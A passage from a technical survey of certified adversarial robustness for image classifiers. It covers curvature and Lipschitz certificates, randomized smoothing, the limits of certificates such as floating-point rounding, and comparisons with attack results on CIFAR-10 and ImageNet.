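The paper also tightens the Lipschitz bounds used in the rule. If an activation's slope always lies between 0 and 1, the paper splits it into a straight line of slope ½ and a remainder whose slope lies between −½ and ½. For the straight part, the weight matrices on either side of the activation multiply into a single matrix. Its norm can be smaller than the product of their norms, because one layer may shrink directions that the other stretches. In the earlier example, one layer triples the first coordinate and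 halves the second, and the other halves the first and triples the second. With such an activation between them, the product of norms gives a bound of 9. The combined matrix has norm 1.5, so the split gives a bound of ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 9 = 5.25.

The paper also tightens the bounds by defining an anchored Lipschitz constant, which fixes one of the two compared points at the image. This is enough because certification only requires comparing the gradient at the image with gradients at other points. The ordinary Lipschitz constant of tanh is 1, but the constant anchored at 2 is less than 0.582, because the steep part of the curve is some distance from 2. On MNIST networks of various depths, anchoring substantially lowered both the Lipschitz and curvature bounds. In a separate test on a six-layer MNIST network, the combination rule gave larger certified radii than Singla and Feizi's curvature bound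 did, with the rest of the certification procedure unchanged.

The table gives the paper's CIFAR-10 results at the usual ℓ2 radii. CRM is an earlier method that trains for large Lipschitz-based certificates, and SLL is the 1-Lipschitz residual layer described earlier.

| Network | Training | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 0.7 million parameters | CRM | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
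| Convolutional, 0.7 million | Curvature penalty | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| 1-Lipschitz, 1 million | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| 1-Lipschitz, 1 million | SLL with curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |
| Fully connected, 4 million | CRM | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| Fully connected, 4 million | Curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |

The penalty raised certified accuracy in every case, but the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the curvature certificate. The penalty also lowers the layers' norms, which would improve a Lipschitz certificate too, and the penalised networks used the modified loss of Prach and Lampert. Computing both certificates for the same trained networks would separate these effects.

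The results are also far from the best on CIFAR-10. The 64-million-parameter LipNeXt certifies 71.2% of images at 36/255 without generated training images, compared with 52.09% here. But LipNeXt is 16 times as large as the biggest network in the table, so the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of certificate is better at equal size.

### Adding another derivative

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, go one step further. They compute the Hessian at the input as well as the gradient, and bound how fast the Hessian can change. Applied to a score gap, their bound is

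m − gt − ½λt² − ⅙Mt³,

where λ is the curvature at the image in the worst direction, or zero if the gap doesn't curve downwards in any direction, and M limits the Hessian's rate of change. To find M, they use a layer-by-layer rule similar to the one for curvature, and they believe theirs is the first practical method for doing so.

This bound can improve on the global limit K if the curvature at the image is lower than K. In the example with m = 1, g = 1 and K = 4, suppose λ is 1. If M is 3, the radius rises from 0.5 to 0.65, but if M is 30, it is only 0.45. Once the Hessian bound is available, the Lipschitz and curvature bounds take almost no extra work, so Entesari and Fazlyab compute all three and keep the tightest.

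The test case was a controller for a simulated quadrotor drone, not an image classifier. The network has six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 tanh units, and the task is to bound where the drone could be over ten time steps. The verifier splits the input range into smaller boxes until the bounds are tight enough. With a tolerance of 0.01, the new bound reduced the number of boxes from 908,000 to 120,000 and the time from 320 to 109 seconds. With a tolerance of 0.001, it needed about a quarter as many boxes, but the time fell only from 555 to 531 seconds.

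Images would be much harder to certify, because splitting is practical with six inputs but not with 3,072. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the quadratic term of the bound also includes a factor equal to the number of inputs.

### Estimated curvature and missing slopes

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) derived the closed formula before these certificates existed, in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. Their version applies to a ball around the image, with the radius capped at the edge of the ball. They had no way to bound the curvature inside the ball, so they computed it at randomly sampled points and used extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to extrapolate to the largest value. The resulting score, called second-order CLEVER, is an estimate, and the true margin could be smaller if the samples miss a region of high curvature.

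They computed the scores for a seven-layer tanh network on CIFAR-10 and compared them with the original CLEVER scores, which use slopes. The second-order score was larger for 82% of images when the rival class was the runner-up, but for only 24% when it was random and 46% when it was the least likely class. The runner-up result fits the earlier observation that curvature helps most when the gap is small, but the least likely class has the largest gap and still had a higher figure than a random rival. Average scores were well below the perturbation sizes found by the Carlini–Wagner attack. For the least likely class, for example, the average score was 0.051 and the attack's average was 0.310.

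A valid curvature bound can also lead to a false certificate if the certificate omits the slope. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found this error in a certificate that Walter and colleagues published the same year. Their certificate uses the curvature of the loss at the end of training to bound how much the loss can rise. They drop the slope term because the gradient of the training loss is zero at a minimum, but that gradient is an average over all training examples, and individual examples can have nonzero gradients that cancel out.

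Opazo's counterexample has three training examples, all with input 1. Two belong to one class and one to the other, so the best classifier gives the first class a probability of 2/3. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss for the first class by 0.00232, but the published formula bounds the rise at 0.000011. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the formula certifies a radius of 0.03, but the move of 0.01 raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance.

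Opazo repairs the certificate by restoring the slope. This gives the same closed formula as before, except that the tolerated rise in the loss replaces the gap and K equals D²/4, where D is the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors in the last layer. In the counterexample, the repaired radius is 0.00043, about a seventieth of the published one.

The omission also matters in trained networks. On five CIFAR-10 residual networks, with a tolerance of 0.1, Opazo found that the radius from curvature alone let the loss rise beyond the tolerance in 24% of cases. The repaired bound held in every test, but it was tight only for very small changes. The median bound was 1.04 times the actual rise in the loss when the change was 1/100,000 of the length of the feature vector, and 38 times when it was 1/100. The repaired radius applies to the features that enter the last layer, not to the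 image.

### What a gradient adds to randomized smoothing

Singla and Feizi also prove that randomized smoothing limits curvature for any base classifier. This suggests that also using the gradient of the vote share could enlarge Cohen and colleagues' certificate, which uses only the vote share. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) derived this improved certificate in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, and Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) derived the same one at about the same time in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*.

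The worst-case classifier for Cohen and colleagues' certificate has a flat boundary and the steepest possible vote share. A smaller gradient rules this classifier out. In the new worst case, the winning class occupies a slab between two parallel boundaries, one on each side of the image. If the gradient is zero, the image lies midway between them. The table gives the radii for a zero gradient, which is the best possible case, in multiples of the noise level σ.

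| Winner's vote share | Vote share only | Vote share and zero gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Levine and colleagues prove that no larger radius is possible from these two pieces of information, so the table shows the most that a gradient can add. The gain is limited because the gradient can be zero even when all the errors lie in two opposite regions around the image, and a perturbation towards either region still meets half of them.

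Measuring the gradient is also hard in high dimensions. Levine and colleagues estimate its length by comparing the noise in pairs of votes, and the number of votes they need grows in proportion to the number of pixel values. For a 90% vote share on a CIFAR-10 image, their error formula requires about 800 million votes to rule out the flat boundary, even if the true gradient is zero. For MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, it requires about 13 million. This agrees with their experiments on those small images, where certificates did not grow significantly until they used 10 million votes.

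Mohapatra and colleagues designed a more efficient estimate. They multiply each vote by its noise, split the results into two halves, and compare the averages of the halves. The number of votes needed then grows only with the square root of the number of pixel values. They used 200,000 votes per image on CIFAR-10, but the certified ℓ2 radius still increased only marginally, so the number of votes is not the only obstacle.

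They found larger gains for other kinds of perturbation, because the region they certify is not a ball. It extends least in the direction in which the vote share falls fastest. The worst ℓ1 perturbation changes a single pixel value, and the gradient rarely points in such a direction, so certified ℓ1 radii grew significantly. Certified ℓ2 radii also grew significantly for perturbations that change only the red values of an image. Smoothing with uniform noise still gives larger ℓ1 radii, but does poorly in ℓ2.

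In theory, still higher derivatives would help more. Mohapatra and colleagues show that all the derivatives at one point together determine a Gaussian-smoothed classifier everywhere, and therefore where the winning class keeps more than half the votes. But this is far from practical, because estimating even the full gradient by simple averaging would take about 10 billion votes for a CIFAR-10 image.

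Levine and colleagues also propose dipole smoothing, which doesn't need the gradient. It takes votes in pairs, adding the noise to the image for one vote and subtracting it for the other. If both votes in a pair are wrong, the two errors lie on opposite sides of the image, and no single perturbation can move towards both. The number of votes needed doesn't depend on the number of pixels. However, only pairs with two wrong votes enlarge the certificate, and they may be rare. If 10% of votes are wrong and the two votes in a pair are independent, the radius grows only from 1.28σ to 1.31σ. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Levine and colleagues found modest improvements, mainly with a million votes per image and for images with small radii.

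Information about the base classifier's confidence can add much more. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) averages the network's confidence scores over the noisy copies instead of counting votes, and uses the whole distribution of those scores. If a two-class network gives the winning class a score of 0.55 on every noisy copy, the average alone certifies a radius of only 0.13σ, since the same average could come from scores of 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest. The full distribution rules this out and, if known exactly, certifies an unlimited radius. Estimating the distribution of a single score doesn't become harder as images get larger, and using it gave significantly larger certified radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than the average alone.

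## What does a certificate leave unproved?

The methods described so far bound slopes, curvature or vote shares, but they all prove the same kind of statement. For a classifier f, an input x, a norm and a radius r,

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

A certificate covers every perturbed input x′ within the certified radius, regardless of the attacker's method, knowledge or computing power. Retraining the network, choosing another image or measuring the perturbation in another norm requires a new proof. The certificate also compares two outputs of the same classifier without using the true class, so a certified prediction can be wrong.

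### Stable but wrong

Brau and colleagues point out that if a classifier is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees only that nearby images get the same wrong label. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the extreme example of a smoothed classifier that ignores its input and always assigns 75% of the votes to the same class. Cohen and colleagues' formula certifies a radius of 0.67σ for every image, yet this classifier would be right on only 10% of CIFAR-10 images. Certified accuracy avoids the problem by counting only correctly classified images, but computing it requires labels, which the user of a deployed classifier doesn't have.

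A certificate can still show that an attack did not change the predicted class, if the size of the attacker's change is limited. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, consider a classifier that refuses every input with a certified radius below ε. If it accepts an image that an attacker has moved by at most ε, then the original lies inside the certified ball and has the same predicted class. This is compatible with Cullen and colleagues' first theorem, which states that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the image. An attacker who moves the image further than ε can place it well inside another class's region, where the classifier also certifies it, and nobody can tell from the image alone how far it has moved. As Mangal and colleagues note, an attacker can also exploit refusal by making the classifier refuse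 so many inputs that it becomes less useful.

Certificates can even help an attacker, who can skip searching inside a certified ball. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses certificates this way. It produced norm-minimising adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. The perturbations the attack finds still lie outside the certified radius, so they don't refute any certificate.

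### Attack images with convincing certificates

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) built images that a classifier gets wrong but still certifies. Their Shadow Attack penalises what people would notice: abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, large shifts in a colour channel's average, and different changes to red, green and blue. It sets no limit on the perturbation's norm. The result looks like a soft change in lighting. To attack a smoothed classifier, they lower the average loss for a wrong class over 400 noisy copies of the image, so that the classifier assigns most of the copies to that class.

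The table gives mean certified ℓ2 radii for Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers.

| Data | σ | Natural images | Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attack images had larger radii on average at the various noise levels, but their figures show smaller average radii for ImageNet at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1. They tried only ten wrong classes there to save computation, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

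All these certificates can be valid, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge. If two images have different predicted classes, their certified balls can't overlap, so the distance between the images is at least the sum of the radii. For a natural image and an attack image with the average CIFAR-10 radii at σ = 0.5, that distance is at least 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12, so each image lies well outside the other's ball.

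The attack also worked on networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with the relaxation method CROWN to certify ℓ∞ perturbations. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, nine small networks correctly classified and certified 27.9% of natural images on average, but misclassified and certified 33.1% of the attack images. Anyone who took a certificate as a sign that an image was genuine would have trusted the attack images more often than the natural ones.

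### What a test-set average hides

Certified accuracy is an estimate from a sample of images. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality, which Mangal and colleagues recommend for this purpose, gives 95% confidence that the estimate exceeds the true value by at most 1.2 percentage points. To save time, studies of randomized smoothing typically certify only 1% of the ImageNet validation images, or 500 images, which raises this bound to 5.5 points.

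This reasoning covers only new images from the same source. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) lists as a limitation that high certified accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness under a strong shift in the data. A certificate computed for an unusual image is as valid as any other, but fewer such images may receive one, and the classifier may misclassify more of them.

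An average can also hide a group of very fragile inputs. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, plant such inputs. They choose training images that seem close to a decision boundary, switch their labels to the runner-up class, train the network, and then test whether a small perturbation restores the original class. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 1% of the training images altered, a perturbation of size 8/255 in ℓ∞ did so for 91.10% of the altered images that the network had learned. An ordinary attack of the same size succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images. Because the planted images were meant to be fragile, the 91.10% is not an estimate for natural images. Fragile images are also compatible with valid certificates, since their certified radii should be small, and only a counterexample inside the certified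 radius would refute a certificate.

### How much does an ℓ2 ball cover?

An ℓ2 certificate also covers ℓ∞ perturbations, but only much smaller ones. If each of d coordinates changes by at most c, the ℓ2 norm is at most c√d, so an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55.4, so the usual ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (0.141) guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.0025, or two thirds of a grey level. Stored images change in whole grey levels, so the certificate doesn't cover every image in which each colour value differs by at most one level. It does cover a change of one level in any 1,296 of the 3,072 values, or of 36 levels in a single value. Covering the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

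When an attacker switches norms, a certificate still holds within a smaller radius, which a theorem by Cullen and colleagues gives. Their claim that switching norms can negate any certificate is therefore too strong in general. At the radii common for CIFAR-10, however, the radius that remains in ℓ∞ is almost zero.

Changes that leave an image's meaning intact can have large norms. In a 32 × 32 picture that is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge by one pixel changes 96 colour values by the full range, which gives an ℓ2 norm of √96, about 9.8. Turning a black 5 × 5 patch white gives a norm of 8.7. Both are more than 60 times the usual certified radius. For rotations, Mangal and colleagues point to methods that certify a range of angles instead of a ball of pixel changes, but each family of changes needs its own proof.

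### Votes and failure probabilities

In randomized smoothing, the guarantee holds only for the voting classifier, so a system that runs the base network once on the original image has no certificate. Each certificate also has a chance of failure, usually 0.1%, which can be greatly reduced without more noisy copies if one accepts a slightly smaller radius. With 90,000 of 100,000 votes for the winner, Cohen and colleagues' method certifies a radius of 1.26σ at a failure rate of one in a thousand and 1.25σ at one in ten million. At the lower rate, the chance of any failure among 10,000 certificates is at most 0.1%. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% failure rate per certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses and that lowering it requires far more noisy copies, but both rates in this example use the same number. The time needed for 100,000 votes is a stronger objection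 to smoothing than the remaining uncertainty.

### When the arithmetic differs from the proof

The proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. In single precision, for example, adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0. Rounding can affect the computed radius, the noise used in smoothing, and the network's own outputs.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for errors in the radius computed for unaltered classifiers. Their search moves an input towards the decision boundary by exactly the certified radius, then tries neighbouring floating-point values. It found violations of the certificate more than 50% of the time on random linear classifiers, up to 23% on a linear MNIST classifier and up to 15% on an MNIST neural network. These rates are based on the perturbation's length as the computer calculates it, which rounding may have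 made shorter than the true length. When Jin and colleagues required a guaranteed upper limit on the length to stay within the radius, the rates were lower but not zero.

Subtracting a fixed safety allowance from the radius doesn't solve the problem, because the error depends on the data and the model. In experiments, it ranged from 10⁻¹³ to 10³. The proposed alternative is interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper bound through every operation, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up.

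Floating-point rounding can cause a larger failure in randomized smoothing. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) constructs a classifier for a single number x that checks whether (x − a) + a returns exactly x, with a = 210/255. The check almost always succeeds when x is a plus noise, but only 46% of the time when x is 0 plus noise. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around a, even though the smoothed classifier assigns 0, only 0.82 away, to the other class.

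The proof requires the noisy copies of two nearby inputs to overlap, but here rounding leaves traces that distinguish them. Voráček and Hein used the same trick on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Their classifier was certified at radius 3 on all 1,000 test images they considered, although each image had an adversarial perturbation of size 1 or less.

They repaired the procedure by drawing noisy pixel values directly as whole grey levels, using random integers whose probabilities they can control. If all images share the same noise samples, the time per CIFAR-10 image rises from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. Certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points on the networks they tested, and they found no ordinary network on which the old procedure was substantially wrong.

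Lipschitz certificates usually underestimate the margin, but Murray (2026) shows in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that this slack doesn't always cover rounding errors. The certifier he tested works in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness, but the networks run in single precision. A network that rounds is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. On three ordinarily trained image networks, Murray found counterexamples only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search around the certified test images at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3 found none.

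He then altered the networks by adding a huge constant to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling its effect at the output. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but single-precision numbers just below a million are 1/16 apart, so the network loses finer detail. With a constant of one million, the MNIST network kept 98.33% accuracy and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For the CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

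Murray's certifier subtracts a proven bound on the rounding error from the score gap, and it rejected every known counterexample. In single precision, it lowers certified accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding error with a higher-precision copy of the network raises the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. Running the networks in double precision eliminates the drop in certified accuracy.

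The result also depends on the order in which a machine adds numbers, which can vary between machines or even between runs. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in a chosen environment. All the verifiers they tested missed this. Verifying the network in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the deployed network computes a different function. Rounding is therefore a minor concern if the owner trained the network normally, but a serious one if the network came from a supplier trying to cheat an inspection.

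### When the true class changes inside the ball

A larger certified radius is not always better. If the ball contains an image that people would assign to another class, the certificate proves that the classifier gets that image wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this problem, called excessive invariance, on MNIST. For each digit, an automated method finds the closest training image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and uses it to alter the digit within the permitted perturbation size. The study also used some images made by hand. People labelled the altered images, and an image counted as successful if more than 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

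| ℓ∞ limit | Automated images with a new label | Hand-made images with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4, but it agreed with human labels on only 60% of images altered automatically within that radius and 12% of those altered by hand. The network kept its original answers, as the certificate guaranteed, even when the alterations had changed the correct label. A radius of 0.4 is close to the largest meaningful radius in this norm. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could hold valid certificates for images of two different classes.

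This result limits when certified accuracy can be read as a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Mangal and colleagues prove that bound under two assumptions they call mild: images of different classes must be at least 2ε apart, and the true class must not change within ε of any image. The first is easy to check on a dataset, and standard datasets satisfy it. But the second concerns altered images that no dataset contains, and MNIST violates it at ε = 0.4.

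Current certificates for photographs are far from this limit. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which took an ℓ2 perturbation of 19, while ImageNet certificates are usually for radii of 1 or 2. Random noise with the same norm leaves the goldfinch in the picture, so an ℓ2 radius cannot separate harmless changes from meaningful ones. They also prove that a distance measure that always matched human judgement would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

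### Is ℓp certification worth pursuing?

Mangal and colleagues defend research on certified robustness but acknowledge that its practical impact is unclear, since companies deploy vulnerable models and few use certified defences. They consider the objection that the ℓp threat model is both too weak and too strong. Real attackers aren't limited to changes within a small ℓp ball, yet exploiting the whole ball requires control over every pixel. They reply that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement for security-critical systems. They also argue that nobody can formally specify similarity of meaning. A second network could judge whether two images are similar, but an attacker might fool both networks.

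The minimum-requirement argument is a good reason not to trust a classifier that fails at small radii, but a weaker reason to trust one that passes. A certificate is most useful where something outside the classifier limits the perturbation, such as a known maximum error in a sensor.

Another objection is that certification reduces accuracy too much. Mangal and colleagues respond with an argument similar to the earlier one about signed distance, citing Leino's 2023 proof that if the classes are far enough apart, there is an accurate and robust function that a simple Lipschitz check certifies exactly. They concede that such a function may be hard to learn and may need a larger network than robustness alone requires.

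Cullen and colleagues warn that certification may provide more "security theater" than security, because users who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections. They argue that this complacency could outweigh the benefit of partial protection. This is plausible, but they support it with an analogy to differential privacy, not a study of people using certified classifiers. Their practical advice doesn't depend on this argument. They recommend certifying in the norm that attackers are likely to use and explaining what a radius means for the data at hand, because a ball of radius 2 around an image may contain many other clean images or none.

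The two papers agree on nearly all of the mathematics. Mangal and colleagues ask how useful a guarantee is against an attacker who stays within the stated norm, while Cullen and colleagues are concerned about attackers who go outside it and users who don't know the limit exists.

The objection to ℓp norms is even stronger for language models, because an attacker can append a meaningless string to a prompt, which is not a small change to a fixed list of numbers. Cullen and colleagues mention certificates based on edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions) for sequence classifiers. Mangal and colleagues hope that transformers with known Lipschitz constants will one day allow some guarantees for language models.

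ℓp certificates can still apply to the image input of models that take both images and text. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) uses 10,000 noisy copies per image to certify the features that three image encoders, including CLIP, pass on to other systems. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the model's final response into classes, such as commands for a robot or harmful and harmless answers. The smoothing proof then applies to the class of the response if the sorting's error rate has a known upper limit, but the wording can still change within a class. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), certification suits the components that process images, but certifying a whole model, including how it combines images with text, generates its answer and follows instructions, remains difficult.

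## How far are certified radii from what attacks achieve?

A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, so the difference between these two figures measures how good the proof and the attack are. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this difference is only 0.4 percentage points for one network trained for certification. The same network's certified accuracy is 41 points below the accuracy under attack of the best adversarially trained network, but that difference is mostly due to how different the two networks are.

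### What a fair comparison needs

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack must describe the same classifier, norm and perturbation size to be comparable. With randomized smoothing, the attack has to target the vote, because the certificate doesn't cover the base network. Using the same test images also helps. If a network has certificates for 4,716 of 10,000 images and classifies 4,846 correctly under an attack, exactly 130 images are neither certified nor broken by the attack. With separate samples of 500 images, a difference of a few points could be chance.

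A gap between a network's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack can arise because the proof fails to certify some robust images or because the attack fails on some vulnerable ones. The size of the gap doesn't show how much each contributes. To find out, one can improve the proof or the attack and see which accuracy changes, or compute the true robust accuracy by exact verification. Mangal and colleagues point out that accuracy under attack also depends on the date, since it uses the best attack available at the time.

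Limits on pixel values can widen the gap further. An attacker usually has to produce a valid image, but many certificates cover the whole ball around an image, including points with pixel values below 0 or above 1. If the classifier assigns one of those invalid points to another class, the certified radius must be smaller than the distance to that point, even though no attacker could use it.

A small gap between certified and true accuracy at one perturbation size also doesn't show that the certified radii are close to the margins. Suppose three images have margins of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and a method certifies exactly half of each margin. At size 0.12, certified and true accuracy are both two thirds, so the looseness doesn't show. At size 0.2, true accuracy is still two thirds but certified accuracy is one third.

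### Li and colleagues' tests against real attacks

In their 2019 paper on additive noise, Li and colleagues both certified and attacked their smoothed classifiers. They used PGD for ℓ∞ perturbations and the Carlini–Wagner attack for ℓ2, and compared the classifiers with TRADES on MNIST and CIFAR-10 over a range of perturbation sizes.

Li and colleagues allowed for the noise by averaging the gradient over several noisy copies of the image and assuming that the attacker knew the noise level. As another check against gradient masking, they computed perturbations on a network trained with Madry and colleagues' method and applied them to both defences.

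The smoothed classifiers did slightly worse than TRADES against small perturbations and better against large ones, especially in ℓ2. Increasing the noise likewise lowered accuracy against small perturbations and raised it against large ones. The network was vulnerable without noise at prediction time, so its training alone did not make it robust.

These comparisons are between two upper bounds, so the smoothed classifier would look better than it is if the attack on it were weaker. TRADES also trains against perturbations only up to a chosen size, and one would expect its accuracy to fall beyond that size. This may partly explain the smoothed classifier's advantage at large sizes.

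Li and colleagues acknowledge "a noticeable gap" between the certified accuracy of their classifiers and their accuracy under attack. They suggest that the bound may be loose or that stronger attacks may yet appear. Cohen and colleagues soon confirmed that the bound was loose, with a formula that certifies a larger radius for the same classifier.

The number of votes also contributes to the gap. Li and colleagues used σ = 100/255 in the attacks on CIFAR-10. At that noise level, their formula gives a certified ℓ2 radius of at most about 0.57 for 100 votes, even if the votes are unanimous. Certified accuracy is therefore zero at any larger radius, however robust the classifier is. An ℓ2 radius of 0.57 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ perturbations of up to about 2.6/255, so these certificates do not cover most of the ℓ∞ perturbations that attackers commonly use.

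### Attack certificates

An upper bound on the margin normally comes from searching for a successful perturbation. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* instead derives one from the same curvature limit that gives the certified radius, and calls this bound an attack certificate.

As in the formula for the certified radius, m is the score gap to one rival, g its slope at the image and K the curvature limit. Now move straight in the direction that shrinks the gap fastest. At first the gap shrinks by g per unit of distance. The curvature limit prevents this rate from falling by more than K per unit, so the gap at distance t is at most

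m − gt + ½Kt².

If this expression reaches zero, it does so at

r = (g − √(g² − 2Km)) / K,

and the decision boundary can be no further away than that. It is enough for one rival to overtake the winner, so the attack certificate is the smallest such distance over all rivals.

With a gap of m = 1, a slope of g = 1 and a curvature limit of K = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.90 and the attack certificate is 1.17, so the margin for that rival lies between them. With K = 0.5, the two distances are 0.83 and 2. With any larger K there is no attack certificate, because the slope might flatten before the gap closes. The method works best for images with a small gap and a steep slope, on networks with low curvature.

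The paper tested the method on a six-layer fully connected CIFAR-10 network trained with a curvature penalty, which had a clean accuracy of 56.19%. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, certified accuracy was 47.16% and accuracy under PGD was 48.46%. The method produced attack certificates for 808 images, and 645 of these (6.45% of the test set) were for perturbations no larger than 36/255. Robust accuracy at that radius is therefore at most 56.19 − 6.45 = 49.74%.

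The paper concludes that the true value lies between 47.16% and 49.74%. But a successful PGD attack also proves that an image is vulnerable, and counting these successes lowers the upper limit to 48.46%. PGD succeeded on 773 correctly classified images, so at least 128 of them had no attack certificate at that size.

This order is expected. An attack certificate guarantees that a single step of a known length along the gradient reaches the boundary. An attack that tries this step will find the same vulnerability, and PGD can find others by changing direction between steps. The certificate's advantage is that nobody has to run an attack on the images it covers.

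The paper's "certification gap" is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that have neither kind of certificate at the chosen size. In this experiment it is 2.58 percentage points, or 258 images. Counting PGD's successes leaves 130 images undecided.

### Where proof and attack nearly meet

The gap is even smaller for a five-layer network trained with CROWN-IBP and listed on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. At an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 8/255, its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy lies between the two, so a better proof or attack could change either figure by at most 0.40 points.

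Both networks were trained to lower the same bounds that their certificates use. An ordinarily trained network with the same six-layer design as the curvature-trained one had 61.89% clean accuracy but 0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. We can't tell from that zero alone whether the network is fragile or merely hard to certify. In Tsuzuku and colleagues' measurements on another ordinarily trained network, the loose layer-by-layer bound caused most of the gap.

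Exact verification removes the uncertainty about the proof. For a ReLU network and ℓ1 or ℓ∞ perturbations, finding the nearest adversarial perturbation is a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables indicate whether each ReLU is on or off. If the solver finishes, it gives the exact margin, but this can be slow. Mangal and colleagues report that leading verifiers could need up to five minutes per case to settle at most 80% of cases on a small adversarially trained residual network.

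Singla and Feizi's curvature method answered this question without such a solver for their small penalised MNIST networks at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.5, at least for the two classes compared in each calculation.

For much larger networks without attack results, clean accuracy gives a crude upper bound on robust accuracy. For the largest CIFAR-10 LipNeXt of Hu and colleagues, certified accuracy is therefore at most 11.0 points below true robust accuracy at 36/255 and at most 36.9 points below it at 108/255. A strong attack could give a tighter upper bound.

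### The best certified and the best attacked networks

RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD, the FAB attack and the gradient-free Square Attack. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced the ranking, cites a large study in which AutoAttack improved on almost all of the original evaluations. The organisers also accept attacks designed for a particular defence and show the lowest known accuracy for each network. They don't require these attacks, because they take a lot of time and nobody can standardise them. The ranking concentrates on defences without proofs, which is one reason why certified and attack results seldom appear side by side.

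*VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust networks, published between 2018 and 2024, in the CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. It counts 20 for ℓ2 perturbations of 0.5, which exceeds 108/255 (about 0.42), the largest size that papers on 1-Lipschitz networks usually report. For ImageNet, it counts 30 for ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports the highest ImageNet accuracy here, 71.0% under AutoAttack in the ℓ∞ norm. The network had a billion parameters and was trained on a billion images.

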